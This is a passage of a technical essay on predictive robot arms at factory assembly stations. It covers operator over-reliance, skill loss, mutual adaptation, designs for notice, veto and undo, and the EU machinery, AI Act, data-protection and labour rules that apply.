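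People's reactions to robots that take the initiative are also mixed. In *Impact of Robot Initiative on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Munzer, Mollard and Lopes (2017) had ten people assemble a toolbox with a two-armed robot, three times in each of two conditions. In one, people used a tablet to instruct every action, such as handing over a piece or holding it in place. In the other, the robot learned from the first assembly, then started an action itself when its confidence was high enough and asked for confirmation when it wasn't.

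In Munzer and colleagues' experiment, people found the robot that took the initiative more helpful but were also more afraid of it. Nine of the ten still preferred it. Participants also rated its behaviour as closer to their expectations, so surprise alone can't explain the fear. The robot sometimes failed because its movements were imprecise, and the researchers suspect that people would be less afraid of one that made fewer mistakes. Participants in both conditions wanted the robot to take more initiative. With ten people and a few assemblies each, the experiment can't show whether the fear would fade, or whether people feared being hit or disliked losing the initiative.

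In *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution* (2016), 18 participants worked best with a robot that helped whenever it could. But they preferred deciding when the robot should help to having it step in only when it detected that they needed help. Stepping in at those moments draws attention to a difficulty, which may explain why people liked it less. In *Effects of proactivity and expressivity on collaboration with interactive robotic drawers*, 20 people did an assembly task with drawers that an experimenter secretly controlled. Drawers that acted unprompted could dominate the interaction.

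An operator whose sense of agency has weakened may wait for the robot arm to begin a step that she could start herself. The first check is to ask her, after a few ordinary cycles, who decided on the last step and whether she could have changed it.

### Relying on the machine and losing the skill

An operator who over-relies on the machine stops checking it although she could, while one who has lost skill can no longer do the work well without it. The two problems often develop together, but they need different tests.

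An operator can reasonably check less when a machine becomes more reliable. Suppose a robot arm makes 1,000 fetches a day and brings the wrong bearing once in 200, and the operator catches 90% of these five daily errors. An engineer then reduces the error rate to one in 20,000, or about one wrong bearing a month. She looks less carefully and catches only 30%, but over 100,000 fetches the number of wrong bearings that get past her still falls from 50 to 3.5. The danger is that a software update or a new supplier's packaging later pushes the error rate back to one in 200. If she still catches only 30%, 350 wrong bearings get past her over the same number of fetches.

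Operators can rely on machines too little as well as too much. Bainbridge cited a study by Sinaiko in which people let the computer make most of the assignments when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy. In another study she cited, operators performed worse with a computer's help because they made the decisions anyway and then also had to check the computer's. An operator may therefore work against a station at the busy times when it is designed to relieve her.

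Bainbridge argued that when operators' skills deteriorate, they lose fine control of timing and force first. An experienced process operator changes a setting with a few well-judged actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After a long period of only monitoring, an experienced operator can start to work like an inexperienced one. The operator also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which demands more skill than usual.

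Bainbridge added that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations couldn't be expected to have the same skills. A gearbox station could have the same problem. An assembler who learned the job before the robot arrived can carry on when the robot fails, but a trainee who has only been handed the next tray may not know the order of work. The station may cope well with breakdowns for several years, until the experienced people leave.

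There is very little long-term evidence on how much skill operators lose. Participants built only four gearboxes with the robot in the experiment by Berretta and colleagues, and only six toolboxes in the one by Munzer and colleagues. The breakdown experiments in the meta-analysis show what happens when automation fails after working reliably for part of an experiment, but skills may take months to fade. Saghafian and colleagues repeat the warning about lost skills, but their review doesn't measure how fast people in production lose them.

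A factory can collect this evidence itself by recording each operator's time, errors and order of work when she does the job without the machine, first before installation and then every few months. Trainees need separate figures because they have no earlier skill to lose. To test for over-reliance, the factory can compare the wrong parts the scanner stopped with those the operator had already noticed.

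### When the operator and the model adapt to each other

An operator soon learns which movements the machine predicts correctly. If a wrong fetch delays her, she has a reason to avoid the movements that triggered it. The model then trains on her adapted behaviour and assigns a higher probability to people working this way. Each adjustment makes sense on its own, but together they can remove variation that the work needs.

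In this invented example, 30% of shafts at the gearbox station fit tightly, and those gearboxes are easier to build if the bearing goes in first. Operators initially follow this rule. The arm always brings the tray for the part that operators take more often, so starting with the bearing takes longer. Each month the model retrains on the latest records, and operators then give up a fraction of their remaining bearing-first starts equal to half the model's new probability that they will take the shaft first. In the first month that probability is 70%, so they give up 35% of those starts, which fall from 30 to 19.5 per 100 gearboxes.

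| Month | Bearing-first starts per 100 | Correct predictions | Gearboxes per 100 built in the harder order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 70.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 19.5 | 80.5% | 10.5 |
| 3 | 11.7 | 88.3% | 18.3 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 93.5% | 23.5 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 96.5% | 26.5 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 96.5%, although the model hasn't become any better at recognising what an operator needs. By the fifth month, operators are building more than a quarter of the gearboxes in the harder order.

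The model also becomes less responsive to the operators who still want the bearing. If an operator doesn't glance at the shaft bin and moves her hand away from it, a model using these cues and the likelihoods from the earlier example would give the bearing a probability of 80% in the first month. With the prior from the fifth month, the same behaviour would give only 25%, so she would have to signal her intention far more strongly to get the same response.

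The speed of the loop depends on operators building on last month's habit. If they judged each tight shaft afresh and gave up the same fraction of those starts, the bearing-first share would settle at about 18% instead of approaching zero. Operators might also ignore the arm's mistakes if those mistakes caused little trouble. No production study cited here has followed such a loop over months, so its real size is unknown. But the onCue and thermostat users described earlier did take the first step, changing what they did to suit the software.

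Some loss of variation is welcome. Factories standardise work on purpose, and an operator and a robot can coordinate better if each is predictable to the other. But *The ironies of human factors* (2025) calls variability an "indispensable asset" and argues that few common human-factors solutions would work without it. An engineer therefore needs to know whether operators at a station varied their work out of habit or because the parts differed. To find out, the engineer can switch off the predictions for a few shifts, see whether the old variety returns, and compare rework on the tight-fitting gearboxes with the predictions on and off. Recordings from before the installation are essential, because everything recorded later includes the operators' adaptation.

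### When the data set the pace

A machine that predicts operators' actions collects a detailed record of them, including pauses, reaches and the duration of each step. Managers can use this record to set the pace of the line or compare workers. The operator then loses control to managers, even though she can still override the machine.

The pace can increase without anyone deciding that it should. If a supervisor sets each week's target at an operator's median cycle time from the week before, and the operator works 2% faster than the target to be sure of meeting it, a 40-second cycle shrinks to less than 33 seconds after ten weeks. A controller that brings parts earlier whenever the operator speeds up can have a similar effect, even if no supervisor sees the data.

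Monitoring can also discourage the operator from overriding the machine. If each override appears in a report as a stoppage, she may accept a wrong tray rather than explain why she sent it back. The manager then sees a station that seems to need no correction. This is a version of the double bind that Woods described, because the operator is still responsible for the output, but using her authority to correct it now counts against her.

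Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She saw this as evidence of how much people value their skill. It also shows that the mode operators are recorded using may depend on who is watching. This is a single anecdote from a process plant, so it can't show how common the behaviour is in assembly. The experiments discussed here took place without a supervisor who could use the results against the participants.

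Estimates of fatigue or workload are unreliable, which makes them an especially poor basis for judging individuals. They might do little harm if the machine only uses them to offer a slower pace, but they could do real harm in an appraisal. The law limits such uses, but the engineer should also find out who can open the data and which decisions they have based on it. If overrides fell soon after supervisors gained access, operators may be overriding less because supervisors can see the data, rather than because the predictions improved.

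### A first diagnosis

Several of these problems can produce the same behaviour. An operator who hesitates may be confused about the mode or have found a damaged thread. The table therefore pairs each sign with a check that helps confirm or rule out the likely cause.

| Sign | Likely cause | First check |
|---|---|---|
| She pauses, looks up at the arm or repeats a reach | Mode confusion | Compare the arm's responses to the same movement at the same step on different days |
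| She restarts slowly after a stoppage | She has fallen out of the loop | Pause fetching at a safe moment and ask what comes next before she looks |
| She waits for the arm to begin steps she could start | Weakened sense of agency | Ask who decided on the last step and whether she could have changed it |
| Wrong parts get past her although the difference is visible | Over-reliance | Compare the errors she noticed with those the scanner stopped |
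| Work without the arm is slower or less accurate than before | Loss of skill | Repeat the timed run from before installation, with trainees counted separately |
| Accuracy rises while everyone's order of work becomes the same | Mutual adaptation | Switch off the predictions for a few shifts and compare with recordings from before installation |
| Overrides fall or the pace rises once supervisors can see the data | Control has passed to management | Find out who uses the data and for which decisions |
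| She never uses the override | Good predictions, or an override that comes too late or costs her too much | Time whether she can stop a wrong action before it matters, and ask what happens when she does |

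## Giving the operator notice, a veto and a way back

The pump operator can use an override only if she knows in time what the arm is about to do and stopping it is less trouble for her than putting up with it. Regardless of any legal duty to communicate planned actions, these conditions lead to requirements that an engineer can check at the station.

| The operator can | At the pump station |
|---|---|
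| See what the machine has inferred | A small display shows "building type B" |
| See what it will do next, and why | The display adds "next housing: 4 of 6 screws done", and the arm turns towards the rack |
| Stop it | A key beside her hand halts the fetch |
| Undo it | A second press sends the housing back |
| Correct the inference | She changes "type B" to "type A" |
| Switch adaptation off without penalty | The arm fetches only when she calls, and her quota allows for that |

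The stop key must be separate from the emergency stop. If an operator can reject a housing only by shutting the station down and restarting it, she will probably accept the housing.

### Showing what the machine has inferred

Bellotti and Edwards argue in *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001) that a system that acts on inferences must show its users what it knows, how it knows it and what it is doing about it. They call this intelligibility and illustrate it with a thermostat. If a room is hot but the thermostat shows a reasonable setting, the occupant can work out that the air conditioner is faulty. Without the display, she couldn't tell a fault from a bad setting. Similarly, a display that reads "type B" helps the pump operator tell whether the system made a wrong inference or the arm picked up the wrong housing.

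Bellotti and Edwards also warn against separating the software that draws inferences from the software that acts on them. If a separate predictor sends the arm's controller only the command "fetch type B", the controller has no explanation to display. The predictor has to send its evidence too, and engineers need to design the connection between the two programs to carry it.

The electronic whiteboard in *Range* shows why a display should include the cause of a change. Sensors measured how far people stood from the board, and software used the distance to switch between showing pictures and accepting handwriting. Early versions highlighted only the resulting mode, so when a bystander or an object triggered a change, groups took a long time to find out why. Later versions added four dots that showed which distance zone the software had placed people in, and users found mistakes easier to understand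 and repair. The paper presents a proof of concept without a controlled trial, so it gives no figure for the improvement.

The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an experimental US Army helicopter cockpit of the 1990s, let its two crew members correct the software's estimate of which tasks they were doing. The software used that estimate to choose what information to show on their screens. *The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate* (Miller and Hannen, 1999) describes four small text displays that showed the inferred mission context, each crew member's most important current task and the software's own. A pilot could press a display to replace a wrong task with the right one.

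Correcting the estimate is more efficient than correcting each of its effects. If the pump software has wrongly inferred type B and the operator only sends back the housing, the next one will be wrong too. Changing the display to "type A" corrects every later fetch. Miller and Hannen's evaluation relied on crews' opinions after simulated missions, so it can't show how much the four displays contributed to performance.

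### Showing what the machine will do next

A machine can give notice through motion. When someone approached the *Range* whiteboard, its pictures moved slowly to one side instead of vanishing, so people could see what was happening and grab any picture they wanted to keep. The software also grouped pen strokes it inferred belonged together, but it outlined the groups only when the writer stepped back, so they didn't distract her while she was writing.

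For robot arms, the corresponding idea is legible motion. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes legible motion, which lets an observer infer the goal quickly, from predictable motion, which is what she expects when she already knows the goal. An arm reaching for the left of two neighbouring trays would usually take the direct path, which is predictable. If it swings a little further left at the start, its path is longer but shows sooner which tray it is going to.

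Their legibility score is the average probability that an observer gives the true goal during the movement, with early moments counting more:

legibility = ∫ *P*(goal | path so far) × (*T* − *t*) d*t* / ∫ (*T* − *t*) d*t*

Here *t* is the time since the movement began and *T* is its total duration. A rough example divides the movement into three equal parts with weights of 3, 2 and 1. If the direct path leads the operator to give the left tray probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 in the three parts, the path scores 0.65. A curved path that raises these to 0.8, 0.95 and 1.0 scores 0.88. The curve helps most at the start, when she still has time to stop the arm.

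*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) reports a later experiment in which people worked more fluently with a robot whose movements were legible than with one whose movements were merely predictable. Movements planned only to reach the goal without collisions could harm coordination. But a legible path shows the operator only where the arm is going, not why, and gives no notice before the arm starts.

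For information that movement can't convey, Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, offer a useful checklist. They designed CODA, an assistant that can take over routine tasks from air traffic controllers but leaves them in charge of keeping aircraft apart. Each message about a handover answers up to five questions:

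- What changed?
- Which flight or task does it affect?
- Why now?
- What happens next if the controller does nothing?
- What can the controller do about it?

Designers can easily forget the fourth question. An operator who sees "next housing: type B" needs to know whether her silence will start the fetch or cancel it. The rule should stay the same throughout a shift, because otherwise the notice causes mode confusion.

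### Stopping, correcting and opting out

Schmidt and Herrmann (2017), in *Intervention User Interfaces*, propose designing automated systems for occasional intervention instead of constant supervision. They define an intervention as a user's action that diverts a running system from its predefined behaviour. It should take effect at once, and the user should be able to end it easily without remembering the earlier settings. They also want users to be able to explore interventions safely, for example through a preview. A new pump operator could try each key with the arm running slowly and the rack empty.

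*Range* distinguishes an override, which counters something the system did on its own, from undo, which reverses a user's command. People try various ways to stop an unwanted action, and the paper recommends designing the system to register those attempts. At the pump station, the controller could treat pushing a housing back towards the arm as a rejection. Unlike grabbing a picture on a whiteboard, this could injure the operator, so it works only where the safety functions already make contact with the arm safe.

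On the whiteboard, users could regroup wrongly grouped strokes by drawing a line around them, which took no more work than grouping them by hand would have. By the same standard, exchanging a wrong housing should take the operator no more key presses than calling for the right one.

Designers also need to distinguish a one-time correction from a lasting change. Schmidt and Herrmann give the example of a commuter who may take a different route to work for just one day or because her workplace has moved. An operator who sends a housing back may mean "not yet", "wrong type" or "never fetch at this step". If the software treats all three as evidence against its prediction, it will learn the wrong thing from two of them. One key can reject the current housing without affecting later predictions, so the operator doesn't have to accept an unwanted housing for fear of retraining the predictor. A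 separate setting can change the rule.

How long an opt-out should last depends on what it switches off. Schmidt and Herrmann write that truck drivers regularly cause accidents after switching off distance-based braking and forgetting to switch it back on. They recommend limiting how long interventions last. A time limit is sensible for a function that protects people, if anyone should be able to switch it off at all. Automatic fetching only saves time, and an arm that starts fetching again by itself could surprise an operator who thinks it is off. Her opt-out should therefore last until she ends it, with a lamp to remind her and the next operator that fetching is off.

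The operator can opt out without penalty only if she can meet her target without the adaptation, so the plant has to base the target on cycles in which she called for each housing herself. She also needs to know who can see that she opted out. Bellotti and Edwards want users to know what information a system captures, how it processes it, who has access to it and for what purpose. The operator should be able to read these details about the override log at the station before she first presses the key.

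### When a veto comes too late

Suppose the station also has an engraver, inside a closed guard, that marks each housing with its pump type. Software infers the type from the parts the operator has picked up, then starts the engraver and lights a lamp at the same moment. The needle reaches the metal 0.8 seconds later, and a housing with the wrong mark has to be scrapped. If the operator takes 1.2 seconds to notice the lamp and press stop, she is 0.4 seconds too late to veto the mark, however reliable the stop key is.

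Starting the engraver 0.4 seconds later would not solve the problem. If 1.2 seconds is her average response time, roughly half of her responses take longer, and the engraver also needs time to stop. Suppose 95% of her responses take 2.0 seconds or less and the needle stops within 0.2 seconds. The needle must then reach the metal at least 2.2 seconds after the lamp comes on, so the engraver has to start 1.4 seconds later than before. Even then, one in twenty attempts to stop it may fail, and she can't stop it at all if she doesn't see the lamp.

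If she has to wait for the engraver, the delay adds 23 minutes over 1,000 pumps. A start button that takes half a second to press would add about 8 minutes, and it would be safer for the housing because the engraver would never start without her command. An announced automatic start makes sense only if she has other work to do during the delay, or if the software can announce the engraving earlier without delaying it. Even then, a command is better if scrapping an occasional housing is unacceptable.

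Response times measured while someone waits for a lamp will be too short, because an operator at work is usually busy with something else. CODA's designers initially gave controllers five seconds to veto a handover. In the final workshop, two expert controllers said that five seconds was much too short, ten would be better and fifteen better still. Two opinions don't establish the right figure for air traffic control, let alone for a factory, but they are a good reason to time vetoes during real work.

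Veyrié and colleagues also defined a commit point, the moment when CODA starts to carry out a task. Until then, the controller can take the task back. She can still take charge afterwards, but she has to correct any effects through normal procedures. The engraver's lamp could likewise change colour when the needle touches the metal, to show the operator that pressing stop will no longer save the housing.

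### Experiments on explanation and consent

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested notice and consent together. Twenty-four US Army aviators each worked through four ten-minute sessions of a computer simulation. They responded to lights, answered radio calls, kept a moving circle on a target and managed fuel. When a model estimated that an aviator's workload was too high, software took over one of these tasks or suggested doing so. When the model estimated that the workload was too low, the software gave a task back or suggested doing so.

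The opaque display showed aviators only the switches for each task. The transparent display added a panel with the estimated workload and the thresholds for a handoff. In the voluntary sessions, a switch changed colour to suggest a handoff, and the aviator decided whether to make it. In the forced sessions, the software made the handoff and the aviator couldn't reverse it.

| Average result | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
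|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Anticipation of what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Workload rated after the session (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Gaze time on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

The study by Vogl and colleagues is poor evidence that explanations either help or hurt, because its conclusions disagree with its data. The researchers conclude that transparent displays increased workload and impaired both multitasking and anticipation, and they recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoffs. But their averages show better multitasking and much better anticipation with the transparent display, and workload ratings that barely differ. The table above reverses the sign of the multitasking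 scores, because the researchers had negated them so that higher numbers would mean more workload.

The text and the data do agree that aviators understood the situation better when they decided on the handoffs themselves. Part of this advantage may come from the test questions, since one was about which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and aviators who had made the handoffs themselves were more likely to know. Forced handoffs also left the aviators with no control over the automation, so the experiment can't show how they would have done with software that acted first but accepted a veto. The transparent panel gave them control as well as information, because it let them adjust how the software made its decisions.

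Aviators also spent less time watching the automated fuel task in the voluntary sessions. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as greater trust, although trust scores on their questionnaire did not differ significantly. Less watching can also be a sign of over-reliance.

In *Do concurrent task demands impact the benefit of automation transparency?*, Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft (2023) found that the effect of an explanation depended on how busy people were. Participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions with the help of automated advice that was sometimes wrong. When this was their only task, more information about how the automation had reached its advice helped them use the advice more accurately. When they had other tasks as well, the extra information led to faster decisions, higher trust and a tendency to agree with the advice.

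A busy operator may therefore treat an explanation as a reason to agree instead of something to check. She needs information that she can verify at a glance. She can check "type B" against the order sheet, for example, but not a probability of 0.93. CODA's controllers also preferred short alerts, with details available on request.

### Whether the notices use up the attention saved

Every lamp, message and confirmation uses some of the attention that implicit interaction is meant to save. Schmidt and Herrmann call this the feedback dilemma. Suppose pressing a call button takes the pump operator 0.5 seconds and looking at a notice takes 0.4 seconds. If she looks at every notice, implicit fetching saves her only 100 seconds of attention over 1,000 fetches. Confirming every fetch would take more attention than pressing the call button, because she would have to notice the question before pressing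 a key.

The objection therefore holds for notices she must read or answer every time, but is much weaker for notices she can safely ignore. If she looks up only when the arm does something unexpected, say once in 20 fetches, the notices take 20 seconds of her attention instead of 400. But ignoring them is safe only if missing one does little harm, so the amount of notice has to depend on the action.

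Bellotti and Edwards suggest that if there is only slight doubt about what the user wants, the system should act and let her correct the result. If the doubt is significant, it should ask her to confirm, and if there is no real basis for an inference, it should offer her a choice. They blame much of the frustration with automatic correction in word processors on software that acts even when the doubt is large and is then hard to stop or correct.

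When a machine handles physical objects, the designer has to supplement their rule by checking how easily the operator can reverse an action and whether she has time to stop it. The calculation for when to ask includes how bad a wrong action would be, but it works only if the operator sees the question and answers it. Even slight doubt matters if she can't correct the result, as with the engraver.

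| | She has time to stop it | She doesn't have time to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| She can undo it in seconds | The machine acts, its movement gives notice, and one key reverses it | The machine acts, shows what it did, and one key reverses it |
| Undoing it costs parts or several minutes | The machine announces the action and waits long enough for a veto | The machine asks and treats silence as a no |
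| Nobody can undo it | The machine prepares the action and waits for her command | The same |

In the bottom row, having time for a veto makes no difference, because the operator may miss the notice and her silence would then not mean consent. Protective stops remain the exception, and the display can explain them after the arm has stopped.

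## Meeting the law on machinery, AI and worker monitoring

Telling the pump operator what the arm will do next is good design, and it will soon be a legal matter in the European Union. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It is one of four sets of rules that can apply to the station.

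| Rules | Who has the duties | What they govern at the station |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | The manufacturer | How the arm starts, learns, stops and announces its actions |
| AI Act | The provider of an AI system and the employer who uses it | Inferring emotions, and using AI to manage workers |
| Data-protection law | The employer | Any recording that someone can link to an operator |
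| National labour law | The employer | The say that workers' representatives have over monitoring |

A factory that builds the station for its own use counts as its manufacturer. It can also become the manufacturer of a machine it bought if it makes a change that the original manufacturer did not plan, and that change creates a new hazard and requires, for example, new guards that alter the safety controls.

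### What machinery law requires of a machine that learns

The Machinery Regulation generally allows a machine to start only when someone deliberately uses a control provided for that purpose. But in automatic mode, a machine may start, restart or change its operating conditions without an explicit command, provided that this doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. A robot arm that starts moving when the operator reaches for the last screw relies on this exception.

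The exception is much narrower when someone works with a guard removed or a protective device disabled. The mode selector must then prevent any action on the machine's sensors, voluntary or not, from operating a hazardous function. If the maker can't achieve this, other measures must make the area safe. Implicit triggers should therefore be off during such work.

Further requirements apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy:

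- The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Software that performs safety functions must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- The risk assessment must include foreseeable hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves.

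No machine may change its own settings or rules where this could lead to a hazardous situation, even while it is learning. The pump station's software may therefore learn when to fetch a housing, but it must not learn to raise the arm's speed limit.

Under the ergonomic requirements, the machine must allow for differences in people's size, strength and stamina, and its interface must suit the people likely to use it. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also respond to people appropriately and communicate what it is going to do and why. Information must not overload the operator, however, so a screen that explains every fetch at length could meet the duty to communicate but still break the rules. Designers should also avoid a "machine-determined work rate", a requirement that is hard to reconcile with a controller that brings housings earlier whenever the operator speeds up.

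The Regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. A model that retrains every month on the station's own data seems to fit the term. A network that the maker trained once and then froze is harder to classify, because it learned from data but doesn't change in use. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a law firm's overview, treats any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions as needing outside certification. A maker who thinks a frozen network isn't self-evolving should get an assessment body's opinion before relying on that view in a design.

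Whether a component needs outside assessment depends on what it does. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* confirms that outside assessment is compulsory for everything in Part A of the Regulation's list of higher-risk products. According to Gowling WLG, products in Part B need it only if the maker hasn't fully applied harmonised standards, which are European standards that give a presumption of compliance.

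| Component at the station | Place on the list | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model that only decides when to fetch | Not listed | Not required for this model |
| Scanner that detects people, or logic unit that performs a safety function | Part B | Only if the maker hasn't fully applied harmonised standards |
| Self-evolving model that performs a safety function | Part A | Always |

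This gives manufacturers a commercial reason to keep predictions out of the safety layer. If they build a self-evolving safety system into a machine, the Part A procedure covers only that system, not the whole machine.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The AI Act, the EU's general 2024 law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that needs outside assessment, or because it is used for a purpose such as managing workers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties and exempted machinery from most of the Act's product rules.

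Before this change, a learned safety component in a machine would have had to meet the requirements of both laws. Now only a few AI Act provisions apply to it directly, mainly those on classification and testing in real conditions. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

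Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls the interval a "two-year limbo". The article gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI braking fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why. It also objects to letting manufacturers rely on AI Act standards in the meantime, because standards can't create protection that the law doesn't guarantee.

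Machinery law still has no specific rules on training data or bias, as critics say. But from January 2027, a new forklift with self-evolving braking software will need outside assessment and will have to record its safety-related decisions. The AI Act's duties for such components had also not yet begun to apply, so workers lost a protection they were still waiting for.

The Omnibus also clarified what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. A system used only for convenience, user assistance or better performance doesn't count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The earlier paper test, which assumes that every prediction is wrong, can help identify these exceptions. A fetch predictor that fails this test is a safety component, even if its maker calls it something else.

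| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's bans, including the one on inferring emotions at work |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to tell people when an emotion recognition system is in use on them |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, including worker management |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for safety components of products, with the matching machinery requirements due by the same day |

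These dates were current in early October 2026 and could change again. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026) covers a separate proposal to amend the Machinery Regulation's rules on digitalisation and technical specifications. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the Act.

### Emotions, fatigue and intentions

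Article 5 of the AI Act bans using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A breach can cost a company up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Fatigue falls outside the ban. The Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it, treat pain and fatigue as physical states and give the example of detecting tired pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. Stress is harder to classify, because a raised heart rate can come from lifting a gearbox or from anxiety. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices, the safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not general monitoring of stress at work. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

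The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, which can include data on how a person moves. Read literally, this could cover software that predicts from an operator's hand movements that she will pick up a shaft. But the recitals' examples are all feelings, such as anger and amusement, and the recitals exclude detecting gestures unless the system uses them to infer emotions.

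A hand tracker that times deliveries is therefore probably not an emotion recognition system. If a court decided otherwise, the ban wouldn't apply, because it covers only emotions. But the system could then be classed as high-risk, and the employer would have to tell the operator about it.

The amended Act lists the provisions that apply to high-risk AI in machines, and the ban on inferring emotions isn't among them. The ban might therefore seem not to cover a safety component that infers emotions, but relying on this gap would be risky, since the stated aim of the change was to avoid overlapping rules. A system that only adjusts the pace of work isn't a safety component, so the ban applies to it as usual.

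### Using AI to manage workers

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if its purpose is to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour, or to allocate tasks according to individual behaviour or traits. There are exceptions for minor tasks, but not for systems that profile people. From December 2027, the provider must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard its results and stop it. The employer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Before using the system, the employer must also inform the affected workers and their representatives.

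These duties don't apply to a system already on the market by then unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The duty to inform workers also won't apply to learned safety components in machines, because the requirements that the Commission has to add to machinery law include human oversight but not the AI Act's duties for employers.

### Recording the operator

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever someone can link a recording to an operator. A recording with her face blurred is still covered if the shift roster shows who was at the station. The employer needs a legal basis and a definite purpose, may collect and keep only what that purpose requires, and must tell her about the recording. Her consent is usually a weak basis, because she may not feel free to refuse. If the recording is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, the employer must assess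 its impact before starting. Continuous tracking of employees with new technology will often meet that condition.

Stricter rules apply to health data and to biometric data used to identify someone. Recognising an operator's face to load her settings identifies her, but tracking her hand to time a fetch usually doesn't. A heart rate used to estimate her condition is probably health data, which the employer may process only under a specific exception, such as explicit consent or an obligation under employment law.

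In Germany, under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce or use technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this to any device capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. A camera used only to time deliveries can need agreement because its log would show how fast each operator works. If the employer and the works council can't agree, a conciliation board decides. In a plant without a works council, nobody can exercise this right.

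### How the United States differs

The United States has no general federal counterpart to the Machinery Regulation or the AI Act. Federal safety law mainly requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards and to guard machines. It does not require an assessment before a machine goes on sale, as European law does. No federal law bans inferring emotions at work, but the Americans with Disabilities Act restricts medical examinations of employees, which could affect heart-rate monitoring.

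Illinois state law requires a company to get a written release before it collects scans of hand or face geometry, and people can sue if it doesn't. An employer there may make signing the release a condition of employment. In the EU, that condition would be a strong sign that the operator hadn't consented freely.

### One station in three steps

Suppose a German factory with a works council builds a gearbox station for its own use, with a predictor from an outside supplier, and starts using it in March 2027. At first the station tracks operators' hands to time part delivery. Later the factory adds stress estimates based on heart rate, and then starts sending each operator's pace to supervisors.

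| Step | Duties it adds | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking hands | Machinery requirements, GDPR duties and the works council's agreement | Whether a frozen model is self-evolving, and whether predicting a reach counts as inferring an intention |
| Estimating stress | Compliance with the emotion ban, a GDPR exception for health data and a new agreement | Whether this kind of stress is an emotion or a physical state |
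| Reporting individual pace | A legal basis for the new purpose, a revised impact assessment, a new agreement and, from December 2027, high-risk duties | Whether a report counts as AI monitoring if software recognises the steps but only a timer measures the pace |

The legal requirements for the first step are manageable. A separate scanner protects the operators, so the predictor isn't a safety component. The factory can delete the images once software has extracted the hand positions, and it can agree with the works council that nobody will use the log to compare people.

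The factory should stop at the second step. If the estimates only slow the arm for comfort, the safety exception is unlikely to cover them, and calling the result "workload" doesn't change what the software infers. The GDPR also requires the employer to show that the data are necessary, which is hard when such estimates are so unreliable for new operators and a "slower" key would serve the same purpose. The factory would have a stronger legal case for a system that detects fatigue to prevent injuries, but it would still have to prove that the system works.

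The legal consequences of the third step are easy to miss because it needs no new sensor. The factory collected the hand data to time deliveries and now wants to use them to evaluate workers. If it adapts the supplier's predictor for this purpose, it may also become the provider of a high-risk system and have to meet the design requirements itself. Under the Omnibus, a supplier that has clearly ruled out such a change doesn't have to hand over the documentation the factory would need.

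Supervisors also can't take the figures from the safety records that machinery law requires, because those records exist only to demonstrate compliance to the authorities. The factory could avoid many of these duties by reporting output for the whole line instead, provided the line has enough operators that a supervisor can't work out who was slow.

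## Testing the system before and after it enters use

Long-term evidence of how well predictive stations perform over months of factory production is missing. *Adaptive Automation* (Bernabei and Costantino, 2024) reviewed 181 documents and found few applications in manufacturing, mainly in assembly. Many experiments were simulations or too specific to one case to generalize. The paper also reports that researchers had not evaluated operators' trust and situation awareness in adaptive manufacturing systems.

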